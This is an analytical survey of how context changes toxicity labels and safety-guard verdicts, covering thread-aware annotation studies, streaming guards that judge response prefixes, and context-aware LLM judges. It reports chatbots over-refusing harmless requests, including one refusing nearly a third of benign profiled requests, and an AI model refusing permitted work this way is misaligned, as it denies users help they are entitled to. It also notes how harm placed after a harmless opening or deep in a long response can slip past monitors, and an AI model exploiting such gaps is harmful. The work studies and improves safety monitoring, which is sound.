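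The figures for the news comments are not quite consistent. A fall from 7.2% to 1.2% requires at least 6% of the labels to change, but Xenos and colleagues report 5.3%. The two papers probably used slightly different thresholds for toxicity.

### Why the labels on tweets changed

A changed label doesn't prove that context was necessary. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, went through all 1,070 of Menini and colleagues' tweets whose labels had changed. In 81% of them, the tweet was abusive alone but not in its thread. One of the researchers then judged the reason for each change:

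| Reason | Share of changed labels |
|---|---|
| The context was needed | 55% |
| The annotators had misjudged the tweet when they saw it alone | 21% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so the label was arbitrary | 14% |
| The annotators misjudged the tweet when they saw the thread | 10% |

Nearly half of the changes were therefore mistakes or guesses. These shares depend on one person's judgement, and it can be hard to tell a mistake from a missing piece of context. But they suggest that the raw number of changes overstates the effect of context.

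Anuchitanukul and colleagues also examined the threads behind a sample of 250 changed labels. Tweets that lost their toxic label usually came from neutral threads. One such tweet, full of swearing about "sinister bastards", was a reply to a news story about a python that had swallowed a man, and the phrase referred to snakes. When a tweet gained a toxic label, the most common reason was a negative thread. Sarcasm that was recognizable only from the thread accounted for about 13% of the toxic examples.

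### Does context add toxic labels or remove them?

Context reduced the number of toxic labels on tweets and news comments but increased it on Wikipedia and Reddit. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) still presents the Wikipedia and Twitter results as contrasting findings. Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier Wikipedia study, even though they found a decrease in toxic labels and that study found an increase.

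The amount of context annotators saw can't explain the difference in direction. Menini and colleagues point out that they showed the whole thread, while the Wikipedia study showed only the parent comment and a title. But Xenos and colleagues showed only the parent and found a large fall. In Menini and colleagues' data, the abusive share still fell from 20% to 12% among tweets with just one earlier tweet in the thread.

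Longer threads may still have a larger effect. Menini and colleagues report that seeing the thread reduced the number of tweets annotators labelled abusive by a net 42% when there was one earlier tweet and 56% when there were more than five. This is a fairer measure than the share labelled abusive in context, which was only 6% with more than five earlier tweets, because those tweets were also less likely to look abusive alone (14%, compared with 20% of those with one earlier tweet).

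Sampling explains more of the disagreement. A comment can lose a toxic label only if it had one, and few of the Wikipedia comments did. Clean comments gained a toxic label at about the same rate on Wikipedia (4%) as on Twitter (3%). If the tweets had lost and gained labels at the Wikipedia rates, their toxic share would have fallen from 18% to about 15%, even though the same rates produced a rise on Wikipedia. This calculation is rough because the Wikipedia rate of loss comes from only 11 toxic comments, but it shows that the two studies could find changes in opposite directions even if context had the same effect on every comment.

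The tweets are also an unusual sample because Menini and colleagues could use only those still online. They recovered 55% of the non-abusive tweets but only 38% of the abusive ones, because users had deleted some and Twitter had suspended some accounts. If the worst tweets were the most likely to disappear, the remaining "abusive" ones would include unusually many jokes between friends. On Reddit, by contrast, the search for hateful words deliberately included replies to hateful comments, so the sample had many more clean-looking replies that could turn out to be hateful.

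The choice of annotators, unlike sampling, might explain the fall on the news sites, where at least five in six toxic labels disappeared. Xenos and colleagues compared new annotators with the original raters, so they changed the people as well as the context. Changing the annotators and instructions can remove many labels even when the context stays the same. The original annotators had labelled 1,931 of Menini and colleagues' 8,018 tweets hateful or abusive. When Menini and colleagues had new workers judge the same tweets with new instructions, again without context, the number fell by nearly a quarter, to 1,472.

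Pavlopoulos and colleagues' results vary even more. In addition to the 250 comments, they had annotators judge 10,000 random Wikipedia comments without context and another 10,000 with it. Annotators labeled 0.6% of the comments toxic without context, compared with 4.4% of the 250 comments that a much smaller group of workers had judged under the same condition. That sevenfold difference is larger than any effect of context in the study. The toxic share was again higher with context, at 1.5%, which supports the original finding about the direction of the effect. But the annotators who saw the context also had to say whether the parent comment was more or less toxic than the one they were judging. The researchers added this question because people had been ignoring the context, and it may have made those annotators more alert to toxicity.

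How much a label depends on context also varies with the definition of toxicity. Yu and colleagues define hate speech by the author's intention to vilify, humiliate or incite hatred, which is hard to judge from one sentence. Xenos and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if, among other things, a rater found it profane, and raters can see a swear word without reading the thread. A policy can also prevent context from cancelling a label. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) labels hateful and constructive elements separately, so a reply that defends a victim by insulting the attacker can receive both labels.

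Reading comments in context removes the toxicity label from some that look toxic and adds it to some that look clean. The net effect probably has no general direction, because it depends on the mix of comments and on who judges them. To find out whether their labels are too strict or too lenient, a website's operators would have to test a sample of the site's own comments.

### Few changed labels can still be many of the toxic ones

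In both the Wikipedia and the news studies, only about 5% of the labels changed. Most comments are harmless with or without their threads, so the overall rate would be low even if context strongly affected the rest.

Both groups called 230 of the 250 Wikipedia comments harmless. At least one group called the other 20 toxic, and the groups disagreed about 13 of those, or 65%. The corresponding figure for the tweets is 64%, although their overall flip rate was 13%, compared with 5% for the Wikipedia comments. If only 55% of the changes to the tweets' labels required context, then context still determined the label of about a third of the tweets that anyone had found abusive.

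The number of toxic comments the labels miss may matter most to a moderator. Sixteen of the Wikipedia comments were toxic in context, and annotators who saw them without context missed nine. A classifier that copied those annotators perfectly would miss the same nine, yet it would get a perfect score if researchers tested it on labels that were also made without context.

Datasets of isolated comments can't show that context is unimportant, because a search for hateful words tends to miss comments that are toxic only in context, and raters who see the remaining ones alone mislabel them. The Wikipedia study avoids both problems because it sampled comments at random and showed one group of raters the context. Its 5% figure is a fair estimate for a random Wikipedia comment and its parent, though with 250 comments the true figure could easily be 3% or 9%. The estimate doesn't apply to heated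 arguments or to cases where the deciding information is further up the thread.

The low flip rate suggests that moderators don't need to read the thread for every comment. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict context sensitivity from the comment alone, which is possible because a reply like "NO!!" clearly depends on an earlier comment. Of 250 comments selected from the archive using the model, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of the random sample. Moderators could use such a model to decide when to open the thread, and researchers could use it to build datasets with more of these difficult cases.

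### Classifiers that read the parent

Early attempts to give classifiers the context produced small or inconsistent gains. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several designs, including the language model BERT, and none improved significantly when given the parent comment. Perspective API's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when the researchers pasted the parent comment in front of the one being scored, but the increase could have been due to chance. Each test contained only about 30 toxic comments, too few to detect a modest improvement, so the study can't rule out a benefit.

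Xenos and colleagues found that adding the parent comment to the input reduced Perspective API's errors on context-sensitive comments. There was no benefit on average across all comments because so few were context-sensitive. Even with the parent comment, the errors were larger on context-sensitive comments than on others, probably because the people who labelled the service's training data hadn't seen any context.

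Menini and colleagues report that BERT's F1 was 89% when both the model and the annotators were given single tweets, and 77% when both were also given the previous tweet. The drop suggests that the labels are harder to predict once swearing is a less reliable clue. It doesn't show that context hurts a classifier, because the labels also changed between the two tests, and the researchers don't report how well a model without the previous tweet would predict the labels that people gave with it.

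Yu and colleagues made the right comparison by testing every model against labels from people who had seen the parent comment. F1 rose from 58% to 61% when the model could see it too. With additional training data, it rose from 61% to 64%. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists other studies with gains of 2 to 6 percentage points, but notes that adding generic context often has no effect or makes results worse.

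A more recent study also found little benefit from including the parent comment. Dencker and colleagues collected 7,388 pairs of comments in English and Danish and trained small language models to recognize hateful replies, constructive replies and agreement with the parent. The best model had an average F1 of 82% with the parent and 81.6% without it. This is surprising, since nobody can reliably tell whether a reply agrees with a comment they haven't seen. The model may have relied on words such as "exactly" and "no", or made poor use of the parent. The labels were also noisy because the annotators often disagreed.

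### Large language models with and without the parent

Large language models might use context better than the older classifiers, because they have already learned from a vast number of conversations and can read a whole thread at once. The older classifiers had to learn what context means from a few thousand labelled comments, only a handful of which depended on it. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025), an early test, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy didn't improve significantly when it received article titles, forum rules and the user's posting history. However, that model is now several generations old, and these kinds of context don't include the comment that someone is replying to.

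Yue and Vance tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1.25 million news comments. They found that the models often mistake addressing someone for attacking them. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that human raters had judged non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

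This error can create false findings about conversations. Replies deeper in a thread use "you" more often, so toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but falls slightly according to the human labels.

Among replies, showing Haiku the parent comment widened the gap between its trend and the human one from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level, even though the parent should have helped by revealing that "you" is the person being answered. The human raters hadn't seen the parent, so some of the gap could have come from information that only Haiku had. But the gap was even larger, at 2.05 points, when Yue and Vance used labels that Xenos and colleagues had collected from raters who saw the parent.

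People and models also responded to the parent in opposite ways. Yue and Vance calculated how much more likely a reply is to be toxic if its parent is toxic:

| Labeller | Without the parent | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.48 times | 3.36 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.46 times | 1.24 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.67 times | 1.28 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.70 times | 0.98 times |

One reason seems to be that a rude reply looks milder next to a rude comment than next to a polite one. When given the parent comment, Qwen flagged 27% of the toxic replies to civil comments but only 17% of the toxic replies to toxic ones. The human result is less certain than it looks, because the raters who saw the parent were again different people from those who didn't.

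Yue and Vance showed the models only one earlier comment, and the only commercial models they tested were Claude models. A stronger model with the whole thread might do better. But their results show that a model given the context won't necessarily use it as people do. To check whether it does, researchers need labels from people who have seen the same context as the model.

### Half a sentence

Splitting a comment also removes context. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) created a large natural experiment of this kind in *RealToxicityPrompts* while studying how language models continue a text. They collected 100,000 sentences from the web, split each one in half and had Perspective API score both halves.

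The sample contained 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. About half of the complete sentences therefore scored 0.5 or more, but only 22% of the first halves did, so at least 56% of the toxic sentences had a first half that scored as non-toxic. If the first halves had kept the labels given to the complete sentences, most of the "toxic" labels would have conflicted with the service's scores for those halves.

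The scores of the two halves had a correlation of −0.08, so a toxic first half was no sign of a toxic second half. Gehman and colleagues conclude that the toxicity is usually confined to one half. But the way they chose the sentences probably lowered the correlation. One toxic half can be enough to give a whole sentence a high score, so a sample with so many toxic sentences will contain many with one toxic half and one harmless half. The scores also come from a classifier that may wrongly score a sentence that stops in the middle.

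The experiment also showed that a non-toxic opening is a poor predictor of what comes next. Gehman and colleagues had GPT-3 continue each non-toxic first half 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time. For half of these openings, at least one continuation was toxic.

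## Safety labels for responses that have been cut short

Chatbot responses also lose context when someone judges them before they are complete or keeps only the opening. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must not reveal how mystery novels end. One response begins "Sure! The murderer is" and continues "someone you'll have to discover for yourself." Another begins "I'm not allowed to give away endings" and continues "but keep an eye on the butler, because he did it." From the openings alone, the first response looks like a spoiler and the second looks like a refusal, but only the second reveals the murderer.

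### Response length in safety benchmarks

Benchmarks that test attacks on chatbots usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. Researchers have to set a maximum response length, because long responses cost more to generate and judge. If they stop the chatbot after 50 tokens, a response that opens with a disclaimer and then gives dangerous instructions may count as a failed attack. If a response counts as harmful when any part of it is harmful, and the judge makes no mistakes, raising the limit can turn a failed attack into a successful one but never the reverse.

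When Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing attacks, they found that an attack's measured success depended heavily on how many tokens they let the chatbot generate. Earlier papers had used different limits, so readers couldn't compare their success rates. HarmBench set the limit at 512 tokens, which makes the comparison fair but still leaves out any harm that begins after that point.

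Researchers still use the same limit. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, presents a monitor that estimates risk from the internal activity of the language model writing the response. To test how well the monitor recognizes harmful questions, the researchers let the model write a reply of up to 512 tokens and averaged the monitor's scores over those tokens. The cut probably matters less here than in an attack benchmark, because the label describes the question, which is complete. To test how well the monitor judges the safety of responses, they gave it existing labeled responses and used the highest score at any token.

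### One label for hundreds of prefixes

Users usually see a response while the chatbot is still writing it. A streaming guard is a guard model that checks the response as it is written, so that the operator can stop it partway. The guard has to judge every prefix, the part of the response written so far. A response of 400 tokens has 400 prefixes, but most safety datasets give the whole response only one label.

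The simplest way to label prefixes is to copy the full response's label to each one. This works for safe responses, since a response that contains nothing harmful has no harmful prefix. But in an unsafe response, copying also marks any harmless opening as unsafe. For example, if a response says "I'm not allowed to give away endings" and then gives one away, the opening sentence alone would become a training example of a spoiler.

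*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage with a small detector that monitors the internal activity of the model Qwen3-8B. Trained on copied labels, the detector raised 137 false alarms and missed 10 unsafe responses. When the researchers gradually adjusted the labels to reflect where the risk appeared, it raised 38 false alarms and missed 31 unsafe responses. The published figures imply that the test contained about 530 unsafe responses, so recall fell from 98% to 94%.

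A test on complete responses would hardly have revealed the problem. When only the detector's verdict at the last token counted, F1 was 92.7% with copied labels and 93.7% with adjusted ones. When an alarm at any prefix counted, F1 was 87.7% with copied labels and 93.6% with adjusted ones.

Training data can also teach a guard to ignore the response, even if every label is correct. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) first trained a streaming guard on 478,532 responses, including 144,721 unsafe ones. About 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. The guard could therefore do well in training by judging the question alone.

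Lenin and colleagues tested the guard on 332 questions, each with one response that became harmful partway through and one that stayed harmless. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of the pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful responses, its first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

The guard never flagged only the harmless response. The researchers also take this as evidence that it was judging the question, which is unconvincing because a perfect guard would never flag only the harmless response either. A guard that used only the question would have given both responses the same verdict every time, so the 13.9% suggests that this guard made some use of the response.

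### Labelling the point where harm begins

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an automatic way to find where an unsafe response becomes harmful. For each prefix of the response, several language models write continuations. A guard model that classifies complete responses then labels each result. The prefix counts as risky if at least 85% of the results are labeled unsafe or "controversial", the team's term for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy.

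Next, a larger model judges the risky prefix by itself, with instructions not to guess what comes later. The harm begins at the first token where both checks return "unsafe". That token and all later ones get the label of the complete response, while the earlier ones count as safe.

The bookshop example shows why the second check is necessary. Nearly every continuation of "Sure! The murderer is" would name someone, so using the continuations alone would place the spoiler too early. The judge can correct this because the prefix doesn't name anyone yet. The continuations can also reveal a mistake by the judge, which might flag "First, kill the" even though few continuations would be harmful if the subject is stage lighting.

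The share of unsafe continuations estimates $p$, the probability that the source is unsafe given the excerpt. But this estimate depends on the models that wrote the continuations. If the guard later monitors a more careful chatbot, the same prefix may be much less likely to lead to harm.

Lenin and colleagues instead mark the first character of the passage that makes a response unsafe. For their original training data, a judge quoted that passage and software located the quotation in the response. They left a response unlabeled if two judges disagreed. They then created another 106,043 responses to correct the guard's reliance on the question. Each unsafe response has a safe counterpart that answers the same question in similar words. About half of the unsafe responses begin harmlessly. A model generated the harmless and harmful parts of those responses separately, so it is known exactly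 where the harmful part starts.

HaloGuard 2.0 trains on at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so some unsafe responses lose their harmful passage. Lenin and colleagues give the remaining text no label and ignore it in training, rather than keeping the label "unsafe". They could arguably have labeled it safe, as they do with a harmless opening when the harmful passage is still present, but the only drawback of leaving it out is having less training data.

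Length also causes problems when the guard is in use. If a response is longer than the training limit, HaloGuard scores one window at the beginning and another at the end. This prevents an attacker from hiding harm behind a long harmless opening, but the middle of a very long response can fall outside both windows.

The additional training raised HaloGuard's average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8% to 83.6% and reduced its false alarms from 1,465 to 912. These gains may be smaller on new data, because the researchers designed the additional responses partly around mistakes it had made on the same benchmarks.

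The final guard is an average of the original model and the retrained one. In an earlier version, averaging raised F1 from 76.3% to 81.0%, but the guard's success rate at detecting harm that begins partway through a response fell from 72.6% to 47.6%. F1 counts an alarm on an unsafe response as correct even if the alarm comes far too early or too late. Developers who choose a guard by its F1 may therefore choose one with worse timing.

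Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue that single tokens carry too little meaning to judge, so their guard checks a response sentence by sentence. The "sentences" are often shorter than real ones because the software also cuts at commas. They contain about ten tokens on average. Each label describes the whole response up to that point:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safe | The text is harmless, refuses a harmful request, or discusses a sensitive subject without giving usable help |
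| Uncertain | There are signs of risk, but the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous |
| Unsafe | The text already contains clear harmful help or breaks the policy |

To keep harmful sentences from users, the system holds back each sentence until SentGuard has checked it. In most of the streaming tests, "uncertain" counts as unsafe, so the system can stop a response that contains no harm yet.

### Training without labelled positions

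SingProbe keeps the label of the complete response but gives some tokens more influence in training than others. The weight of token $t$ is proportional to

$$\exp(\beta p_t / T),$$

where $p_t$ is the monitor's current estimate of the risk, and $T$ controls how strongly the weights differ. Early in training the estimates are unreliable, so $\beta$ stays near 0 and all tokens count about equally. It rises towards 1 as the estimates start to differ. If $\beta$ is 1 and $T$ is 0.25, a token with an estimated risk of 0.9 has about 25 times the weight of a token at 0.1.

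In an unsafe response, the harmless opening should then have little weight, so the label "unsafe" has little effect on it. In a safe response, the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm have the most weight. The method resembles multiple-instance learning, in which a label belongs to a group of items rather than to each item.

The Ant Group researchers also created SingStreamBench to test when guards flag a response. A language model labelled each response sentence by sentence, judging all the text up to that point, and people checked the 210 examples in the main version. Some examples take the harmless opening of an unsafe response and continue it harmlessly, so a guard that reacts to the opening will raise false alarms.

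The next table gives average results on the two versions of this benchmark and on an older benchmark. All four methods used the same language model and training data. Kelp is an earlier method from Alibaba. Constitutional Classifiers++, from Anthropic, also gives risky tokens more weight, but does so from the start of training. Ant Group reproduced both methods for the comparison.

| Training method | AUROC for complete responses | AUROC for individual tokens |
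|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every token | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |

Kelp was the best at identifying unsafe responses but the worst at locating the harm in them. SingProbe located harm better than equal weighting did, but no better than Anthropic's method.

Wei and colleagues use the detector's predictions to adjust the copied labels. Suppose the predicted risk at four successive tokens is 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in one pass through the training data. Three quarters of the increase happens at the third token and the rest at the fourth, so the adjusted labels are 0, 0, 0.75 and 1. The researchers blend these with the original label in the second and third passes and use them alone in the last two.

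This method could also reinforce the shortcut that Lenin and colleagues found. If the detector reacts to the question and predicts a high risk at the first token, the whole increase in predicted risk happens there, and the adjusted labels again mark the entire response as unsafe. The ADTGuard results don't rule this out, because an alarm on an unsafe response counts as correct even if it comes before the harm.

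*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a guard built for complete responses to monitor responses as they are written, without training a streaming guard. It applies a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features, and typically selects the 32 features that best distinguish unsafe responses from safe ones. As a chatbot writes, the system adds up these features' activity at each token and stops the response if the total passes a threshold.

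NExT-Guard's average F1 on three response benchmarks was 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the next-best streaming guard. The entire lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF. On the other two, NExT-Guard averaged about 82% and the other guard about 84%. The SafeRLHF scores are hard to interpret because the version of Qwen3Guard for complete responses scores 63% on it in the NExT-Guard paper but 93% in the SentGuard paper. The two teams probably used different data or labels under the same name.

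### Harm already present or harm likely to follow

Copying a complete response's label to its prefixes is reasonable if the guard's score is a forecast. According to Lenin and colleagues, Anthropic's original *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the full response's label as the training target for its prefix scores. If 30% of the training responses with a certain opening are unsafe, the best score for that opening is 0.3, which is the value of $p$. Copying the label is a mistake when people take "unsafe" to mean that the opening itself contains something harmful.

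HaloGuard's labels indicate that a harmful passage has begun. SentGuard's "unsafe" label means nearly the same thing, and its "uncertain" label covers some cases where harm may follow. Qwen3Guard's labels mark a prefix only when it both looks harmful already and would usually lead to a harmful response.

If a prefix is labeled harmful only when it already contains harm, people can check the label by reading the prefix. But a guard trained on these labels should not raise an alarm until the harmful passage has started, so the user sees the first part of that passage unless the operator delays the text, as SentGuard's system does.

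A guard that forecasts harm can stop a response earlier, but it will also stop some responses that would have been harmless. If it stops every response whose risk reaches 0.85, up to 15% of the stopped responses would have turned out safe, even with perfectly calibrated scores. The forecast also has to fit the chatbot. "Sure! The murderer is" should get a higher score if the chatbot often reveals endings than if it often teases readers without revealing them.

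Most of these methods assume that later text can't undo harm. Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard label every token after the first harmful one as unsafe, and Wei and colleagues penalize their detector whenever its risk estimate falls. The assumption makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, which remain usable whatever the chatbot adds, but less sense for labels that later text can cancel, such as misinformation. For example, a response might begin "The moon landings were faked" and continue "is a claim that the evidence contradicts."

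### Accuracy on prefixes and complete responses

The Qwen team built two versions of its guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen, which labels complete responses, and Qwen3Guard-Stream, which labels every prefix of a response. On seven English benchmarks, the largest Gen model had an average F1 of 83.9%, compared with 81.1% for the largest Stream model. The team attributes the gap to differences in design, including the fact that Stream does not have the later text.

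Wei and colleagues trained several guards on examples from a single dataset, then compared them on that dataset. In the right-hand column, a response counts as flagged if the guard flagged any prefix it checked.

| Guard | Designed for | F1 on complete responses | F1 with an alarm at any prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Complete responses | 84.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Complete responses | 85.9% | 79.0% |
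| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Prefixes | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| ADTGuard | Prefixes | 83.9% | 85.9% |

The two guards designed for complete responses lost the most accuracy. ADTGuard improved, which is possible because a guard that can flag a response at any prefix has more chances to catch an unsafe one.

A guard that checks each prefix of a response also has more chances to raise a false alarm. SentGuard divided an average response into 16 pieces. If a guard wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prefixes and its mistakes were independent, it would stop 28% of harmless 16-piece responses. Real mistakes are not independent, because neighbouring prefixes share most of their text, but the risk still grows with the number of checks.

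Yu and colleagues measured this effect on their own test set, StreamSafe, which includes the reasoning that models write before they answer. Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 of 95.3% on the complete responses. The test set has 683 safe and 517 unsafe responses, so an F1 that high means the model flagged at most 7.5% of the safe ones. When the researchers ran it on every sentence-level prefix, it flagged at least one prefix in 45.4% of the safe responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 12.6%.

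SentGuard raised such false alarms at an average rate of 7.4% across five test sets. It detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences. But the researchers counted sentences from the start of the response, so an alarm in the first sentence counts as an early detection even if the harm begins in the fifth.

Two tests compared where alarms occurred with where people thought the harm began. In the Qwen team's test, annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 responses, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's first alarm fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. The team had removed responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the rest were probably easier.

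Fang and colleagues had people mark individual tokens in 300 responses and found that Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to flag content too early. The two results may be partly compatible, because a flag can be a few tokens early and still fall within the right sentence, as it would at "murderer" in "The murderer is the butler".

### False alarms and missing future text

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attributes many false alarms to the guard not having the rest of the response. For example, a guard may stop a response at the word "overdose" even though the response would have gone on to explain how to prevent one. The paper calls this over-refusal, a term more often used for chatbots that turn down harmless requests.

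Their system first checks the response with a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream that has had some extra training. If this guard flags the response as unsafe, a second model based on the same guard predicts a summary of the rest of the response, reasons about the predicted whole and labels it as safe or unsafe. The system stops the response only if both models label it unsafe.

Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o's responses to four sets of sensitive but harmless requests. All the guards in this table have 0.6 billion parameters, which is small for a language model:

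| Guard | Share of responses wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, with the complete response | 17.1% |
| FreoStream without the predicted future | 28.7% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% |

Missing text can explain only part of this problem. Qwen3Guard-Gen received the complete responses and still blocked 17.1%, so if the two guards are otherwise equally good, the missing text accounts for at most about 11 of the streaming guard's 28 percentage points. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream also lacked the later text but blocked only 11.4% in the same test. Elsewhere, the paper gives this version's average as 16.7%, which is still slightly below the small Qwen3Guard-Gen's rate with complete responses.

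FreoStream's success may also have another explanation. Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that a predicted future adds no evidence about what the chatbot will write. The prediction may help a small model make better use of the prefix, but FreoStream also adds explicit reasoning and requires two verdicts to agree. Requiring agreement can't increase false alarms and may reduce them. The researchers removed the prediction and the second verdict together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

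Attacks succeeded only slightly more often when stopping a response required a second verdict. In tests with four kinds of attack on GPT-4o, 12.5% succeeded against the full system, compared with 12.0% when the first guard could stop a response by itself.

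## LLM judges and the situation around a request

An LLM judge can see a complete response and still mislabel it, because the right label may depend on who asked, why, or what happened earlier. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and it recommends eating a little less and exercising more. That is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., 2026) gives this example and measures how much a judge's verdict changes when the judge has information about who asked.

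### The same advice for different people

Kempermann and colleagues collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's model o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular clients. The answers were identical each time. These are the average scores for the three chatbots:

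| User described to the judge | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Generic user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". A judge without the profile gave much higher scores than a judge with it when the user was highly vulnerable, but lower scores when vulnerability was low.

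The researchers didn't check the judge against human experts, so the results don't show which scores are right. A judge given details of debt, illness and isolation might lower its score regardless of the answer's content. Having it rate some answers that are safe for everyone would help test for this.

Real users often mention their circumstances, so the researchers also added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. This raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores from a judge without the profile. Using the facts that professionals considered most relevant or the ones that users said they would mention made little difference, since the two lists were nearly the same. The gap may have remained because five facts were too few, or because the chatbots used the facts poorly.

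Wu, Sun and colleagues built a larger benchmark on the same idea in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*. Its 14,000 scenarios cover seven sensitive domains, with versions that include the user's background and versions that leave it out.

### The same request in different settings

To test whether a judge responds to context correctly, researchers need verdicts from people who have the same context. *CASE-Bench*, by Sun, Zhan and colleagues, pairs each harmful-looking request with a safe and an unsafe context. It describes these contexts using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether someone may share information depends on who they are, who receives it and under what conditions.

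The researchers found that context had a statistically significant effect on people's judgements (p < 0.0001). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. The benchmark has 450 requests in two contexts each, and about 21 people judged each combination. With nearly 19,000 judgements, even a modest effect could produce a p-value this low.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* results page compares seven LLM judges with the majority verdict of human annotators on requests shown in two contexts each. Agreement ranged from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the majority verdict had differed between the two contexts for every request, a judge that ignored the context would have agreed with the majority exactly half the time. The judges therefore seem to have used the context, although the evidence is weaker if the annotators gave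 many requests the same verdict in both contexts.

Sun and colleagues found that the mismatches were especially common when commercial models received a request in a safe context. The models were too cautious about requests that people accepted. All of these models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

What someone said earlier in a conversation can also change a label. *MTMCS-Bench*, by Liu, Kim and colleagues, tests this with paired safe and unsafe conversations about images, including some in which a harmful purpose emerges gradually.

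### Missing context and unused context

A judge may give the wrong verdict because it lacks the context, or because it has the context and doesn't use it. Adding context can fix only the first problem. To tell them apart, researchers can supply the context and check whether the verdict changes in the right direction.

In, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, ran a test of this kind with 157 user profiles. They paired 1,507 requests with profiles that made them harmful, such as a request to buy beer from someone with alcohol use disorder. They also paired 429 requests with harmless profiles, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. The models always received the profile, and the researchers counted how often they refused:

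| Model | Refused when the profile made the request harmful | Refused when the profile was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The paper presents the 18.6% as a low safety score. The comparison with harmless profiles is more revealing, because on average the models refused almost equally often whether or not the profile was harmless. The profile had almost no effect on the verdicts of the guard model Llama Guard 3. It did affect Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, but that model also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests.

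The comparison is rough because the two sets may contain different kinds of requests. Models refused 43.1% of the harmful questions but only 9.9% of the harmful requests to an agent, such as shopping requests. If the harmless set contains fewer shopping requests, the table understates how much the models used the profiles. The researchers also kept only the first 100 tokens of each response, so they may have missed refusals that came later.

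Some of the labels are also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, helping someone with depression buy margarita ingredients counts as unsafe. A model that helps might have ignored the profile, or it might have applied a different policy, under which adults with depression can decide for themselves whether to drink.

A second experiment by In and colleagues gives clearer evidence that models don't fully use the context they receive. Each model listed what it should avoid doing for the user, then responded with that list in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 83.5% of the harmful requests, up from 63.8%, and also fulfilled slightly more of the harmless ones. It had received the same profile both times, so it could not have been using the profile fully without the list. The average for the 15 general-purpose models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

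### Explaining unfamiliar words

Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges use explanations of words that may not appear in their training data. Annotators wrote 194 English requests, 61 of them unsafe, about events and slang that appeared after July 2024, close to when the training data of many of the judges ended. One explanation defines "Bombakhalas" as describing something crazy that is about to finish.

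Thirteen judges classified each request under three conditions: without an explanation, with the correct explanation, and with an explanation from a different request. The correct explanation raised F1 by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. The change ranged from a gain of 0.09 for GPT-OSS to a slight loss for Qwen3. With explanations, Command A and Llama 3.1 70B performed about as well as the stronger models GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Irrelevant explanations caused no notable drop in F1.

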